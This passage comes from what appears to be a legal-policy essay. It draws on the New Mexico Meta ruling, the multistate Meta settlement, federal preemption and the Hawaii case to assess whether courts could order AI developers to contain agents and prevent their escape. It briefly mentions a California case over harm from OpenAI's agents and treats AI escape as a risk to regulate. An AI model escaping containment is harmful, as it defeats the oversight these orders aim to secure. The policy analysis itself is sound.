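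In August Biedscheid held that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly to treat the harm. He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, restricted AI chatbots and required warnings, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. The changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal. The state had asked for an independent monitor. The order requires written compliance reports twice a year for five years, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

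Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's algorithm, endless scrolling or automatic video play, citing Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also refused to order stricter age checks because of a 1998 federal law on children's privacy, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). So the state won on liability but couldn't get the features it considered most addictive changed. An order about containment wouldn't run into these three laws, because it would deal with preventing an agent's escape, not with posts, opinions or children's data.

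The other states settled. Their federal trial began in Oakland on 18 August, a week after a court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and refused to stop the trial, according to a statement from the California Attorney General (2026). On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay 48 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $18 billion over ten years, though California's announcement gives the maximum as $17 billion. About $12.7 billion is guaranteed, and Meta did not admit wrongdoing, according to Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*

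The main changes appear in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift.
- The apps block most use by under-18s between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it.
- Meta hides the number of likes from them and silences notifications at night and during school.
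- Meta must not make false or misleading statements about its safety features.
- An independent auditor gets broad access, reports regularly and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

The two-hour limit is stricter than Biedscheid's, which works out to about three hours a day. Negotiators could also go into more detail than a judge normally would. Lawyers and technical experts had been discussing terms for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026).

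The Meta settlement is a consent judgment, meaning that the parties wrote it and a judge made it a court order, so the judge can enforce it through contempt. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, a federal judge entered it on 26 August, and in return the states gave up their child-privacy claims over data that Meta needs to detect users under 13.

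Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, was the trial's first witness. He objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm, but he praised the section on age checks for its numerical goals and independent tests. In Boston 25 News' *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, he said Meta should be "measured on effectiveness, not effort." An AI containment order should also measure effectiveness, though this is harder for containment than for age checks. Auditors can test age checks on many accounts, while escapes are rare.

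The settlement leaves the algorithms that recommend posts largely alone. Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, complained in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that it reaches the platforms' features "but not the engine that drives them." The states' suits against OpenAI that are mainly about children could easily end the same way.

### Would a developer just pay?

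Sceptics expect litigation to be expensive and mostly futile. A serious case against a large technology company costs millions of dollars. The company can offer a plaintiff money to settle confidentially, and few plaintiffs can afford to refuse. If the plaintiff settles, nobody else learns what the evidence showed, and the company doesn't have to change its practices.

This is a fair description of many private damages suits, including Megan Garcia's against Character.AI. It applies less well to suits by states, whose settlements are normally public. It also applies less well to suits by nonprofits under the UCL, because a private plaintiff can't collect damages under that law and a developer has little to offer except a change in conduct. California courts can make the losing side pay a plaintiff's legal fees if the case enforced an important public right, which would help a nonprofit that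 won. But the nonprofit would have to pay its lawyers for years first, or find lawyers willing to wait for payment.

The sceptics are right that the money is small for Meta. The $1.8 billion a year is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida did not join the settlement, and its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts." Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day of the settlement, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*.

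New Mexico went to trial and won two awards totaling $942 million, or about $450 per resident, while the settlement pays the other states less than $60 per resident. An appeals court could still reduce New Mexico's awards. In AI cases, larger sums would help only up to a point, because the Constitution's limits on punitive damages keep awards well below the cost of a catastrophe. A state that cares most about containment should be willing to accept less money in return for stricter terms and a stronger auditor.

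A more serious objection is that an order against one developer may move dangerous work to another. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The Meta settlement partly addresses this problem with terms that tighten if other platforms accept similar ones. The daily limit for teenagers on Meta's apps would then fall from two hours to one, and the night-time block would get longer. A state could settle with OpenAI on the same basis, requiring a basic containment standard at once and a stricter one when Google and Anthropic sign.

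The payments work less well as an incentive. Another $5.3 billion depends partly on whether rivals adopt similar protections, so Meta has a financial reason to hope they don't, even though it publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to follow. An AI settlement should instead make a developer's payments fall when its rivals join.

A developer also couldn't escape an injunction by renting a data centre abroad, because the order binds the company wherever it operates. The order wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, but of the four orders, only a long halt to training is likely to give Chinese companies much of an advantage.

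Meta threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*. OpenAI could also threaten to withdraw ChatGPT from a small state, but that would not let it avoid an order about its internal tests. To avoid such an order from a California court, OpenAI would have to move its operations out of the state as well as stop serving customers there.

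### Federal preemption

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could block every order based on public nuisance or the UCL. But as of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a statute that overrides state law for AI.

President Trump tried to restrict state AI laws through Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws were deemed onerous. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that an executive order alone can't cancel state laws. He is right, because the president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to displace state law. Butler also pointed out that 99 senators had voted earlier that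 year to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

Pressure against state AI laws can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt them.

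In March the White House also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for other people's crimes. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). The limit on penalties would threaten claims like that of Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting. It wouldn't obviously help OpenAI in California's case, where no outside criminal directed the agents.

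Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in June that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve laws that apply generally, which should include nuisance law and the UCL.

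If the FRONTIER Act passed, a developer could argue that a court-ordered audit was one of the new duties the Act bars. The order to report incidents and admit an auditor is one of the easiest to supervise, but it would then be the most open to challenge. If the Act displaced the relevant parts of SB 53, plaintiffs could also no longer base a UCL claim on them.

The clause preserving general laws would help but might not be enough. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a suit over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between safety devices. The federal statute had a clause preserving ordinary liability, but the Court held that it didn't protect claims that conflicted with the regulators' decision. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue a drug company over its warnings even though federal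 regulators had approved the label. Much would depend on whether Congress meant the federal rules for AI developers as a minimum or as the right balance between safety and progress.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan now favours "floor preemption," which would let stricter state laws stand. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them, so a strong federal law isn't certain either.

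At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said companies need one national standard and that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year preemption provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which is reasonable only if the federal government regulates them.

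### The federal suit against Hawaii

The federal government could also try to stop a state from suing developers at all. On 30 April 2025 it asked a federal court to stop Hawaii from suing oil companies over climate change, and Hawaii sued them in state court the next day.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the federal case in April 2026 for lack of standing. The judge found in the *Order Granting Defendants’ Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) that the alleged harm depended on guesses about which claims Hawaii would bring, whether it would win, how the companies would react and whether their reaction would hurt federal interests. The same court found Tamlyn Hunt's fears about OpenAI too speculative, but here the requirement of a concrete injury protected a state's lawsuit rather than blocking a citizen's.

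A similar federal case against Michigan had failed three months earlier, according to the Hawaiʻi Department of the Attorney General's *State of Hawaiʻi Prevails* (2026). If the Justice Department sued to stop California's case against OpenAI, California could cite both rulings, though neither would bind a court there. The Justice Department would have a better chance against a statute such as SB 53, because the Hawaii judge noted that the federal government hadn't challenged any law the state had passed.

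The ruling doesn't protect Hawaii from a preemption defence by the oil companies themselves, and courts have disagreed about that defence. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out New York City's climate suit because it would in effect have regulated emissions around the world. Two years later Hawaii's Supreme Court let Honolulu's suit continue because it was about deceptive marketing. AI developers could make the same distinction. On that reasoning, an order against false safety claims would be the safest of the four orders and a halt to training the most vulnerable, although no federal statute yet regulates AI training as the Clean Air Act regulates emissions.

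### Leaving the choice to legislatures

Even if no federal law blocks a court order, a judge may think that elected officials should decide how to control AI. Some of the people who won the Meta cases partly agree. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained that his state's 1970 consumer protection law was built "for a totally different world." The director of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said after the settlement that only Congress could make the protections permanent on every platform.

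Congress could also fund more supervision than any judge could provide. The June draft would give a federal AI office $300 million over three years. A judge would rely on the two sides' experts and perhaps an auditor, while handling hundreds of other cases.

These are good reasons to prefer a statute to an injunction, but weaker reasons to refuse an injunction while no statute exists. Legislators or voters can override a court order they dislike, as California's voters did for Uber and Lyft, and a company can ask the judge to change an order when the law changes. A mistaken order to improve containment is therefore much easier to correct than a disaster. A general halt to training is harder to defend this way, because a single judge would be making a very costly choice for the whole country.
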